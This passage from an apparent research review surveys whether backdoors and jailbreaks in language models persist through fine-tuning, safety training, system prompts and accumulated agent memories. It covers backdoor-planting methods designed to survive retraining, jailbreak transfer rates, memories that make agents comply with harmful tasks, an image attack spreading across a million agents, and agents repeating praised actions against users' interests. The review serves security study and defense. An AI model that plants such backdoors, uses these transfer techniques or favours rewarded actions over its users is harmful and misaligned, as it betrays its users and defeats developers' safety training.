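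Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found a sharper contrast in smaller models. They planted backdoors in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights while training them to label sentences as positive or negative. The backdoor made a model give a stock refusal instead of a label when the trigger was present. They then fine-tuned the models in two rounds, first on trigger-free examples of the same task as a clean-up, and then on programming and mathematics, with some labelling examples mixed in so that the models wouldn't forget the old task.

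They compared four ways of planting the backdoor. The simplest used a fixed trigger of rare word-fragments. Another used a trigger chosen to be as easy as possible for the model to learn. A third edited the weights directly, with no training on poisoned examples. The fourth, called P-Trojan, used a trigger chosen so that learning the labelling task would also reinforce the backdoor. Each cell shows the success rates in per cent at release, after the clean-up and after the new tasks.

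| Model | Rare-fragment trigger | Easily learned trigger | Edited weights | Prepared (P-Trojan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100, 70, under 30 | 100, 91, 15 | 69, 48, 51 | 100, 100, 99 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 87, 4, 2 | 100, 77, 29 | 49, 53, 55 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46, 0, 0 | 100, 4, 17 | 53, 54, 52 | 100, 100, 100 |

The rare-fragment backdoor was nearly gone from the two larger models after the clean-up alone. Making the trigger easier to learn produced a backdoor that worked every time at first, but this helped only for a while, so a strong start isn't enough. The backdoor planted by editing weights lost little or nothing in most of the tests, but it worked only about half to two thirds of the time to begin with. In the 1B and 1.5B models, its retention was close to 100%, but its success rate never exceeded 55%.

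### Keeping old skills kept the backdoor

P-Trojan's near-perfect survival depended partly on how the user trained the model. The labelling examples in the second round are a form of *replay*, a common technique in which a developer rehearses old tasks while teaching new ones. Cui and colleagues repeated the second round on the 1.5B model without replay. Accuracy on the labelling task was 81% instead of 88%, and the backdoor worked 67% of the time instead of every time.

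The rehearsed examples contained no trigger, so the user wasn't training the backdoor directly. But P-Trojan links the backdoor to the labelling skill closely enough that rehearsing the skill, which developers do so that a model doesn't lose it, also maintained the backdoor.

Freezing some of the weights had the same effect. The backdoor still worked 100% of the time and labelling accuracy was 95%, but the model solved only 10% of the programming problems, compared with 46% after ordinary training. In this model, the backdoor weakened only when the user let labelling accuracy fall too.

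Rehearsal can work against an attacker. Labelling examples without the trigger almost erased the rare-fragment backdoor from the 1B and 1.5B models, but the same kind of examples kept the prepared backdoor intact. Training that protects a copy against a carelessly planted backdoor may therefore preserve one planted with that training in mind.

Cui and colleagues tested whether the prepared backdoor depended on other details of their set-up. It was at 98% when they reversed the order of the two rounds. It was at 100% after both rounds when they planted it during mathematics training instead of labelling, and also when the further training used a finer-grained version of the labelling task.

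P-Trojan did much worse when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7B software agent. It succeeded in 52% of cases after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for the simple backdoor and 80% for their own preparation. Combining P-Trojan with their preparation gave 100%. All four figures come from the overlapping data, so they probably overstate survival. The agent had to issue an exact command in the middle of a long task, which is harder than replacing a one-word label with a stock sentence, and the user didn't train it on the task that the trigger had been built around. An attacker can thus achieve 99% to 100% survival in small models when the later training goes roughly as expected, but we shouldn't assume that rate for other descendants.

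### Does safety training do better?

The best-known early study of whether backdoors persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained backdoors into models and then gave the models safety training. As Zhan and colleagues describe it, a backdoor that made a model write insecure code stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the model wrote slightly more insecure code afterwards, which could have been noise or a result of the model becoming more capable. The study made it hard to assume that the usual safety training would remove backdoors from an inherited model.

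Later results are more mixed. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes backdoors that researchers planted by controlling 0.1% of the pretraining text. They designed different backdoors to make the model do things such as produce gibberish, repeat private text from its context, change its stated beliefs or comply with harmful requests. All except the one for harmful requests persisted through the training that turned the models into chatbots.

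*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports another failure of this kind of backdoor. The researchers planted it during fine-tuning by teaching the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They then applied clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. At three model sizes, a scoring model then rated answers to prompts with and without the trigger about the same. The researchers take this as confirmation that the backdoor no longer worked.

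In both cases, the hidden behaviour was the one that safety training most directly opposes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a different behaviour against preference training on the same public collection of human judgements, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Its backdoor, planted in pretraining, made a command-line agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The most successful version had a success rate of 92.0% before preference training, 91.3% after it, and 92.7% after subsequent reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

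The two experiments also differed in the models and in how the researchers planted the backdoors, so the preference data can't explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern makes sense. Training that shows a model how to handle harmful requests can overwrite a hidden rule about harmful requests, but there is no obvious reason for it to affect a hidden rule about running commands. If that is right, a copy's later experience protects it mainly against weaknesses related to that experience, and a copy can become much safer in one respect while keeping a backdoor in another.

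*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor against later training that had little to do with it. The trigger was the length of the input instead of any particular words, and prompts over a certain length made the model reveal its operator's private instructions. The researchers planted the backdoor while training the model on programming examples, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. Afterward, the backdoor worked about 40% of the time. It had originally worked every time on prompts just past that length, so it probably kept about 40% of its original success rate.

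The model sorted the articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model with no backdoor, so its accuracy gave no sign of a problem. This is a single experiment, and unlike in the usual design, some of the news articles were probably long enough to set off the trigger. If so, the later training contained direct counterexamples to the backdoor. A backdoor with a conventional trigger might have survived the same training better.

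### The way an attacker plants the backdoor

Backdoors that work equally well at release can last for very different lengths of time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, and then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

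In three runs, Souly and colleagues varied the density of poisoned examples and how often they appeared. All three backdoors worked nearly every time at first, then slowly weakened at different rates. One weakened faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers decline to draw a rule from three runs and suggest that persistence may not be a single property that one number could capture. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive.

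The wording of the planted material mattered even more in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Some planted documents showed example conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the attacker's command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, like system documentation. In the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the attack using the more effective of two triggers had a final success rate of 92.7% with the prose documents and 3.2% with the conversations.

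For these rates, the researchers counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 92.7% rate would require only about an 8% chance per attempt. The figure therefore isn't comparable to the 74% reported by Zhan and colleagues, who gave each agent one attempt. The 92.7% figure may be more relevant for an attacker who can try repeatedly or reach many copies of the same descendant.

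### Small models and single triggers

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and the evidence conflicts on how model size affects survival. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the final success rate rose with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues also found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models. But Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend between 3 and 30 billion weights, and Cui and colleagues found that their simple backdoor survived the clean-up best in their smallest model.

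The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The simple backdoor of Cui and colleagues worked only 46% of the time in the 1.5B model even before the clean-up, so the larger model started with a weaker backdoor. The 30B model of Zhan and colleagues had already lost most of its skill, and its design differs from that of their two smaller models, so size wasn't the only thing that changed. On balance, larger models probably retain rare associations better, but no one has shown this at the size of today's leading commercial models, which also receive far more extensive later training.

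Each experiment also tested only one or two triggers, and the choice could change the result greatly. With the same 4B model, amount of planted text and later training, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking type of file path and 10.5% when it was a string of rare symbols. The file paths appeared in the user's request, while the symbols were in extra material attached to an unrelated task, so the agent had to notice them and abandon that task.

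Chance in training also affects the result. The 10.5% is an average over three models that differed only in their random starting conditions. One scored 20.0%, so the other two averaged about 6%.

The planted responses were also simple. The agents had to issue a fixed command, the classifiers had to give a fixed sentence, and the German-speaking model only had to change language. A backdoor that adapts to its situation, for example by adding a different subtle flaw to each program an agent writes, might be harder to plant or quicker to fade. *Sleeper Agents* came closest to testing this with a backdoor that made the model write insecure code, and that backdoor survived.

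## Do copies with the same weights but different memories stay equally vulnerable?

Copies that differ only in their contexts can respond very differently to the same attack, but these differences give them little reliable protection. Instructions to be careful stop some attacks on some models. Memories of ordinary work have mostly made models easier to attack, and an attacker who prepares for varied histories can make one attack that works on nearly every copy.

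### How the context changes the response

A language model reads text as a series of fragments. For each fragment, it uses its weights to compute a pattern of internal activity from that fragment and everything before it. It then uses the activity at the last fragment to assign a probability to every possible next fragment. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If two copies receive the same attack after different instructions or notes, their activity at the end of the attack differs, and so do their probabilities for the first fragment of the answer.

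Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write this for an agent with a memory as

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

where $x$ is the new task, $M(x)$ is the set of memories that the software fetches for that task, $\theta$ is the weights and $y$ is the response. The copies share $\theta$ and differ in $M$.

Whether a difference in memories matters depends on how close the attack came to failing. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) links refusal to one direction in a model's internal activity, so as a simplification we can think of refusal as a signal that an attack weakens. If the attack leaves the signal far too weak to trigger refusal, a few extra sentences of context probably won't restore it, but if the attack only just succeeds, almost any change might.

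Suppose two copies of the publisher's assistant are asked to write the murderer's diary entry. One copy's notes mention a harmless diary entry it wrote yesterday for the gardener, while the other's mention an editor's complaint about a leaked ending. The copy that wrote the gardener's entry will probably write the murderer's too, but the other may well refuse.

The context also keeps influencing the model as it writes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined attacks that ask a model to play a role. Strengthening the refusal signal made the model start to refuse, but it rebuilt the role from its context as it wrote, which pulled the answer back towards compliance. The attack still succeeded 38.0% of the time with only refusal strengthened, 79.5% with only the role suppressed, and 17.5% with both. This explanation applies to models that don't use the transformer design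 behind most chatbots. In transformers, the signals for role and refusal pointed in similar directions, so they may be harder to separate.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that three chat models took on other personas more readily when researchers shifted the models' internal activity slightly away from the default assistant character. A copy whose history causes the same shift might be easier to jailbreak through role-play, although the researchers changed the activity directly, not through a history.

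### Instructions written to protect

Tan and colleagues tried to protect their fine-tuned descendants through context alone, by adding either examples of safe behaviour or a reminder to follow safety rules. PGP's transfer success rate on the descendants of Llama 2 7B fell from 69.6% to 67.4% with the examples and to 64.8% with the reminder. On DeepSeek's descendants it fell from 89.0% to 85.2% with the examples and to 86.0% with the reminder. On the descendants of Llama 3 8B and Gemma it fell by 1.8 to 5.0 percentage points. In all four families, the attack kept at least 92% of its original success rate.

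These contexts were meant to protect against the attack, so the figures don't measure how a month of processing insurance claims would change a copy's vulnerability. Ordinary notes would probably protect it less, since nobody chose them for that purpose.

Weaker attacks depend much more on the context. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) tested this with system prompts, the instructions an operator places before a conversation. The researchers used an automated tool to collect 300 jailbreaks that worked on a model under one system prompt, then tried them on the same model under another. One prompt was short and told the model to be "helpful, respectful and honest", while the other was long and listed kinds of harmful content to avoid. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the prompt used to collect the jailbreaks on the left of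 each arrow.

| Model | None → short | None → long | Short → none | Short → long | Long → none | Long → short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.7 | 13.6 | 80.6 | 38.0 | 91.0 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 31.0 | 7.0 | 57.7 | 13.7 | 36.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 91.7 | 32.7 | 89.3 | 57.0 | 67.7 | 97.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0 | 85.7 | 92.0 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 91.7 |

These rates would all be 100% if every jailbreak that worked once worked again and the system prompt made no difference, but some are far lower. On GPT-3.5, adding one bland sentence to the system prompt stopped five out of six jailbreaks that worked without it. This is the best evidence against the claim that context gives little protection.

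But the researchers report no second run under the original prompt, and jailbreaks that each work on two tries out of three would lose about a third of their successes on a rerun with nothing changed. A further test helps separate chance from the effect of the prompt. The researchers replaced each system prompt with a close paraphrase, and the empty one with the word "None". GPT-3.5 jailbreaks collected without a system prompt succeeded 70.7% of the time under "None". Chance can therefore explain at most about 30 points of their fall to 13.6% under the long prompt, and the prompt probably caused the rest.

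Transfer also depended on the direction of the change. GPT-3.5 jailbreaks collected under the long prompt kept working 84% to 91% of the time when the researchers relaxed that prompt. An attacker who practises against the strictest context may lose little when attacking copies with looser ones, although this didn't hold for Llama 2 7B Chat.

The same researchers then searched automatically for system prompts that resisted the jailbreaks they had collected. The best prompts cut the jailbreaks' success rate to 0.9% on GPT-3.5 and 0.4% on Llama 2 7B Chat, but the lowest rate on Vicuna 13B was 41.4%. These figures somewhat overstate the protection, because the researchers chose the best prompts using the same jailbreaks they report results on. They also didn't let an attacker search for new jailbreaks against the new prompts. A well-chosen context can evidently block a fixed list of attacks on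 some models, but stopping an attacker who adapts is much harder.

The protection from a system prompt also varied by model in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which describes an attack that edits the refusal direction out of the weights. Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains safety rules, substantially reduced the attack's success on Llama 2 models. Default prompts made little difference on Qwen models, which remained easy to attack even with Llama 2's prompt.

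In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts, written by another model, and sent each version the same 2,622 prompts, nearly all of them attacks. Success rates ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% across the 100 versions, though two copies picked at random would usually differ by less. The main scoring method counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer was vague or useless.

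An overall rate doesn't show whether the versions were vulnerable to the same attacks, but the same study hints that they shared weaknesses. Helm and colleagues tested 220 examples of refused attacks on each of 21 versions to find the best single one to put in front of each prompt. Ten versions had the same best example, and examples chosen for one version beat random examples on 91% of the others. If the same defense helps most copies, they probably have similar weaknesses.

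This kind of remedy makes models refuse more harmless prompts. Helm and colleagues also tested different models, and when each used its own best example, the share of harmless prompts that got an answer fell from 73% to 41%. Harmful answers to new attacks fell by about as much, so the examples mostly made the models refuse more of everything.

A persona can make a model more or less vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B the persona of a safety monitor, and its refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), persona text designed by the attacker cut GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful requests from 99.2% to 0.8%. Adding two protective sentences to the system prompt raised it back to 48.5%, but the same sentences raised the smaller GPT-4o mini's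 rate only from 1.3% to 5.0%. On a second set of requests, they raised GPT-4o's rate only from 2.2% to 18.8%.

### Memories of ordinary work

The closest thing to a test of ordinary experience comes from agents that keep notes on their past tasks. Without changing the weights, Zhao and colleagues let agents complete harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, store short lessons from them, and retrieve three relevant lessons at each step of a new task. They then gave the agents harmful tasks and counted the share they carried out.

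With a fixed store of memories, this share rose by 3% to 49% of its starting rate for all seven models on all three sets of harmful tasks. Retention was therefore above 100% in every case, so experience made these copies more vulnerable.

Longer contexts alone might cause such a change, so the researchers ran a control in which they replaced the memories with the same amount of neutral detail in the agent's instructions. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks the agents carried out, this time with memories that accumulated during use.

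| Model | Web: no memories | Web: memories | Web: neutral text | Household: no memories | Household: memories | Household: neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.0 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
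| Qwen3 8B | 65.0 | 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Neutral text left the rates close to where they started, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories involved described how to complete a task and included nothing about when to stop. Retrieving more of them raised the rate further. The rate rose early and stayed high, even in runs of more than 800 steps.

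*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) found a larger change in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder 480B. The agent worked through a standard set of software bugs three times and distilled strategies from its own attempts. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, and 0.6% succeeded. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded. The other 25% were neither refused nor successful, so the drop in refusals overstates the harm.

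Both experiments used memories of successful, harmless work, which is what most deployed copies would accumulate. The web and household agents did very different jobs and both became more compliant, which suggests that different kinds of work may push copies in the same direction. Neither study reports whether the same requests succeeded before and after the agents gained memories. An agent could become easier to attack overall while resisting a few requests that used to work, and an attacker who knew only those requests would then fail.

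The length of a history has smaller and less consistent effects. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) placed 100 harmful requests in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens. When the request was stated plainly, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b responded safely 98% of the time with no added context and 92% with the longest. When the model had to piece the request together from parts, safe responses fell from 89% to 65%. The larger gpt-oss-120b showed the same pattern. In *LongSafety* (2025), safety declined steadily with length for Llama 3.1 models, but for GPT-4o it dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then barely changed. *LongSafety* took its added text from documents relevant to a safety topic, so the text wasn't neutral padding.

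### Attacks that need a particular history

The argument that different memories protect copies would be strongest if attacks commonly relied on details of a copy's history that the attacker can't see or recreate. Some attacks do rely on history. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that offers refunds to people who haven't asked for one, because its memory links refunds with good feedback. A customer who has learned to exploit this would gain nothing by trying it on a copy that had spent its time on technical support.

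One study gave leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they earned. In more than 60% of cases, the models repeated what had earned praise even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. All copies of a model share this tendency to repeat past successes, but the specific weakness depends on each copy's history. An attacker would need a different exploit for each copy but could find them all in the same way.

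Backdoors can also depend on a copy's history. The survival of a planted backdoor varied with the position of its trigger, and the backdoor triggered by long prompts would activate in a copy with a long enough conversation but not in a fresh one.

An attacker can often supply the conversation history that makes a copy vulnerable. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models which at first refused a harmful request became much more likely to comply as a persistent user kept talking. Refusals kept falling even when a safety classifier rated more of the user's later messages as safe, which fits the idea that a model's earlier concessions make further ones more likely. The researchers caution that a message the classifier passes can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly, so accumulated context may not be the only cause. Either way, the attacker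 can hold the same conversation with every copy.

Repeated attempts also reduce the protection that comes from context. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) made trivial random changes to a prompt, such as shuffling letters or altering capitals, until one version worked. With 10,000 versions, this method succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A copy's different context may act much like one of those random changes, altering which version works without removing the weakness.

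Suppose one copy gives in to 10% of attempts and its sibling, because of its history, to only 5%. If attempts are independent, 50 tries break the first copy 99.5% of the time and the sibling 92.3% of the time, so halving the success rate of each attempt protects the sibling little. It helps more if the operator blocks users after a few suspicious messages, because at two tries the rates are 19% and 10%.

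Being attacked protects an agent better than ordinary work does. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that stores past attacks and turns them into general rules. Recalling these attacks more than halved the success rates of two kinds of attack, and the complete system reduced them to 17.8% and 7.8%. On one test, the agent's performance on harmless tasks fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and it began to refuse 5.1% of them. Zhao and colleagues also found that memories of refusing harmful tasks offset some of the damage from ordinary memories but led to more refusals of harmless requests.

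This protection comes from a text file, so an operator can give it to every copy at once, and a copy can lose it just as easily. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that software that keeps memories based on their usefulness for current tasks may gradually drop a safety rule that is seldom relevant. The paper infers this from how such systems work and doesn't measure it. Weights don't have this problem because nobody prunes them between conversations.

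### A population of identical models

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested one attack on up to a million agents that shared the weights of LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that accepts images. Each agent had its own name, personality, recent conversations and album of pictures. In each round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the picture.

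The researchers altered one picture so that an agent holding it would tend to choose it, ask another agent a harmful question and send the picture along, and the agent that received it would give a harmful answer. To make the picture work on agents with different histories, they developed it on 512 records of conversations among 64 agents. They then released it into a new population of agents with identities that hadn't been used in development. In the million-agent run, they started with the picture in 1,024 agents' albums to save computing time, and almost all the agents had misbehaved before the 32nd round.

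Gu and colleagues used smaller runs of 256 agents to test how much the variety of histories mattered. In one version, the agents exchanged short, similar messages. In another, instructions encouraging them to play their characters produced much more varied conversations. With the narrowest alteration they tabulate, 90.6% of agents were misbehaving in round 16 when the conversations were similar and 81.5% when they were varied. By round 24, the figures were 99.1% and 98.1%. Variety delayed the spread by one to three rounds. Letting each agent remember 15 exchanges instead of 3 didn't consistently slow it.

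Image attacks barely transferred between separately trained models in the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, but here one image worked on almost every agent. The agents' shared weights probably explain much of this, though the attacker's tuning of the image also mattered. Two untuned attacks, an image containing written instructions and a plain text prompt, infected no agents. When half the agents ran on a different model, InstructBLIP, an image developed on both models still reached nearly all of them.

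Gu and colleagues also worked out when such an attack dies out. Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the picture, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks a question of an agent without it, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Half the agents ask questions in any round, and a carrier meets an agent without the picture in a share $c(1-c)$ of the pairs. The average change per round is then

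$$\Delta c = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma$, the share of agents carrying the picture settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, however few carry it at the start. Otherwise it falls to zero. Suppose carriers lose the picture 10% of the time, so $\gamma = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.8$, three quarters of the population eventually carries it. If different histories halve $\beta$ to 0.4, half still does. If they halve it again to 0.2, the share falls to zero. As copies diverge, the damage therefore shrinks gradually, and the spread ends once they differ enough.

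The real runs came close to this limit only when the attack was weak. With a smaller alteration to the picture, Gu and colleagues found several failures. In three that they examined closely, the picture kept spreading from album to album, but the agents carrying it stopped producing the harmful text. The researchers suggest that new conversations had moved beyond what the picture was tuned to handle, which would mean that diverging histories protected the agents. But part of the effect came from the scoring, which counted only exact matches with the intended text, while carriers often wrote something similar.

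## Why do weaknesses survive further training?

Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, but most of those changes have little effect on any particular weakness. Whether a weakness survives depends more on the direction the weights move in than on how far they move. The usual explanation is therefore partly right that weaknesses survive because fine-tuning makes small adjustments and leaves alone most of the structure that jailbreaks and backdoors depend on. Shared origin explains little about some other weaknesses, which also turn up in models with no common ancestor.

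### Predicting survival from the parent alone

If a jailbreak survives because of something already present in the parent, the parent's internal activity should show which jailbreaks will survive. Tan and colleagues tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers that detect one property from a model's activity. This activity consists of the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model computes from the prompt. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed factor, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. A probe this simple can succeed only if the activity already contains the information in an easily readable form.

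The researchers used GCG to develop an attack for each of 400 harmful requests on a parent model, then recorded which attacks worked on both the parent and each descendant. They trained probes on the parent's activity to predict which attacks would transfer, using the results from all but one descendant, and tested them on the one left out. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose with depth and stayed at roughly 75% or higher from about the 15th of its 32 layers. This held even when the descendant left out was the only one trained on mathematics. The probes' only input was the parent's activity, so whatever they relied on was there before fine-tuning.

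How good 75% is depends on the test set. GCG attacks carried over to these descendants only about 24% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right about 76% of the time on a representative set of prompts, but only half the time on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. Tan and colleagues describe balancing the test set for a related probe, which predicted success on the parent, but not for this one. The probes probably did detect a real signal, because the researchers checked the layers they went on to use with a permutation test, which shows how often chance alone would produce such a result.

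The labels are another complication, because a prompt counted as transferable only if it worked on both the parent and the descendant. If the prompts that failed on the parent stayed in the set, a probe could do fairly well by recognizing strong attacks, without learning anything specific to transfer.

A probe can also predict survival without having found its cause. PGP, the attack that the researchers built on these probes, pushes a prompt's activity in the direction that the probe associates with transfer. If the probe has found the cause, the attack should work, and a better probe should make it work better. The researchers compared four kinds of classifier on one descendant of Llama 2 7B.

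| Classifier | Accuracy of its predictions | Transfer success rate of prompts that it guided |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 75.3% | 44% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 77.4% | 69% |
| Support vector machine (non-linear, RBF) | 80.5% | 2% |
| Support vector machine (non-linear, Nyström) | 82.7% | 3% |

The two most accurate classifiers were useless as guides, possibly because a non-linear classifier's curved boundary has no single direction to push in. That doesn't explain the gap between the two linear classifiers, which differed by two points in accuracy but 25 in transfer. A probe can therefore detect a pattern that accompanies transfer without finding what causes it.

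Still, the linear directions seem close to something causal. Transfer rose when the search gave them more weight. It was also 66% when the researchers used only layers where the probe was more than 80% accurate, compared with 55% when they included layers where it was 65% accurate.

Tan and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies a small set of directions in the model's activity, that transferable jailbreaks push the activity out of that set, and that harmless fine-tuning leaves refusal in the same directions. They support the last claim mainly with earlier work, and don't compare the directions in their own parent and descendant models. But their attack gives indirect evidence for it, because it takes all its directions from the parent's activity and still works on most requests to the descendants. If fine-tuning had moved refusal to other directions, pushing in the parent's directions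 should have had little effect.

The same researchers found no layers that fine-tuning reliably left unchanged, so the structure that survives is probably a pattern of activity rather than a block of untouched weights.

### Models that group prompts alike share jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues' similarity score can be used to test whether models with similar representations are vulnerable to the same attacks. For example, two models might each receive requests for an omelette recipe, a pancake recipe, a sonnet, a limerick and a shopping list. Within each model, each prompt is linked to the one with the most similar activity. In both models, the two recipes are linked to each other and so are the two poems, which makes four shared links. The shopping list is linked to the omelette recipe in the first model and to the limerick in the second. The models share four of the six different links,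 so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67.

The real test uses 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours for each, so a score of 0.5 means that two models share about 67 of a typical prompt's neighbours. If the neighbours were picked at random, the two models would share about one.

Angell and colleagues compared 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They sent each model 10,329 attack prompts, made by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten answers to each prompt. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. For each pair of models, they measured how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether its best answer on the other would score at least 0.5.

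They measure prediction with the *AUROC*. This is the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the second model had a higher average score on the first model than a random prompt that failed on the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs had a high one, so similarity seems to be enough for jailbreaks to transfer but not necessary. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

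The AUROC measures whether the same prompts do relatively well on both models, not how many succeed. Even if very few prompts succeed on one model, the AUROC can be high if those few were also the strongest on the other. In most of these pairs, the two models differ in size or developer, so they can't be copies of each other. The result supports the idea that a copy's vulnerability follows its representations, but it doesn't show how quickly either changes after copying.

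### Making two models more alike

Similarity and transfer might be correlated only because developers who train models in similar ways produce both similar representations and similar gaps in refusal. To test this, Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar through *distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher).

The researchers used three teacher-student pairs, each combining models from different families: Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen2.5 14B. The students trained on the teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the students' ability to refuse, the researchers added 5,120 refusals that the students had written before the training. The training data included none of the teachers' responses to harmful requests.

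Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. It rose most for the Gemma and Qwen pair, from 0.28 to 0.42, which works out to an increase from about 44 to about 59 shared neighbours out of 100 for each prompt. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12.

After distillation, jailbreaks that worked strongly on the student were more likely than before to work on the teacher. This held at every threshold the researchers tried for a strong jailbreak, both for the fixed list of prompts and for GCG attacks developed on the distilled student. The teacher didn't change, so the student had become a better stand-in for it. Training the student on harmless answers was enough to produce this effect, which suggests that many jailbreaks depend on how a model represents text in general and not only on its refusal training.

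This is the best evidence that similarity causes transfer, but it has gaps. The researchers selected a new set of strong jailbreaks at each stage of distillation. If the student became harder to jailbreak along the way, the prompts that still counted as strong would be better on average and would work better on any target. The experiment had no student distilled from a third model, which would have shown whether this happened. Transfer also didn't closely track similarity as both rose, which the researchers attributed to measuring similarity at only one layer.

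Distillation brings unrelated models together, while copies begin at a similarity of 1 and move apart. If similarity causes transfer, drift that lowers similarity should lower transfer too, but these experiments never made two models less similar. They do suggest that a copy could stay just as vulnerable after a lot of further training if that training barely changes how it groups prompts.

### Why direction matters more than distance

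Zhan and colleagues work out what a single step of training does to a weakness. Training reduces a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. An attack also has a loss, which is low when the model is likely to do what the attacker wants. A *gradient* lists, for each weight, how fast a loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of the training loss.

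Call the weights $\theta$, the step size $\eta$, the gradient of the training loss $G_{\text{train}}$ and the gradient of the attack's loss $G_{\text{attack}}$. After one step the weights are $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{\text{train}}$. For a small step, the change in the attack's loss is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so

$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{attack}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{attack}} \cdot G_{\text{train}}$$

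The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is negative, the gradients oppose each other, so training raises the attack's loss and erodes the weakness. If it is zero, training leaves the weakness alone. If it is positive, ordinary training reinforces the weakness.

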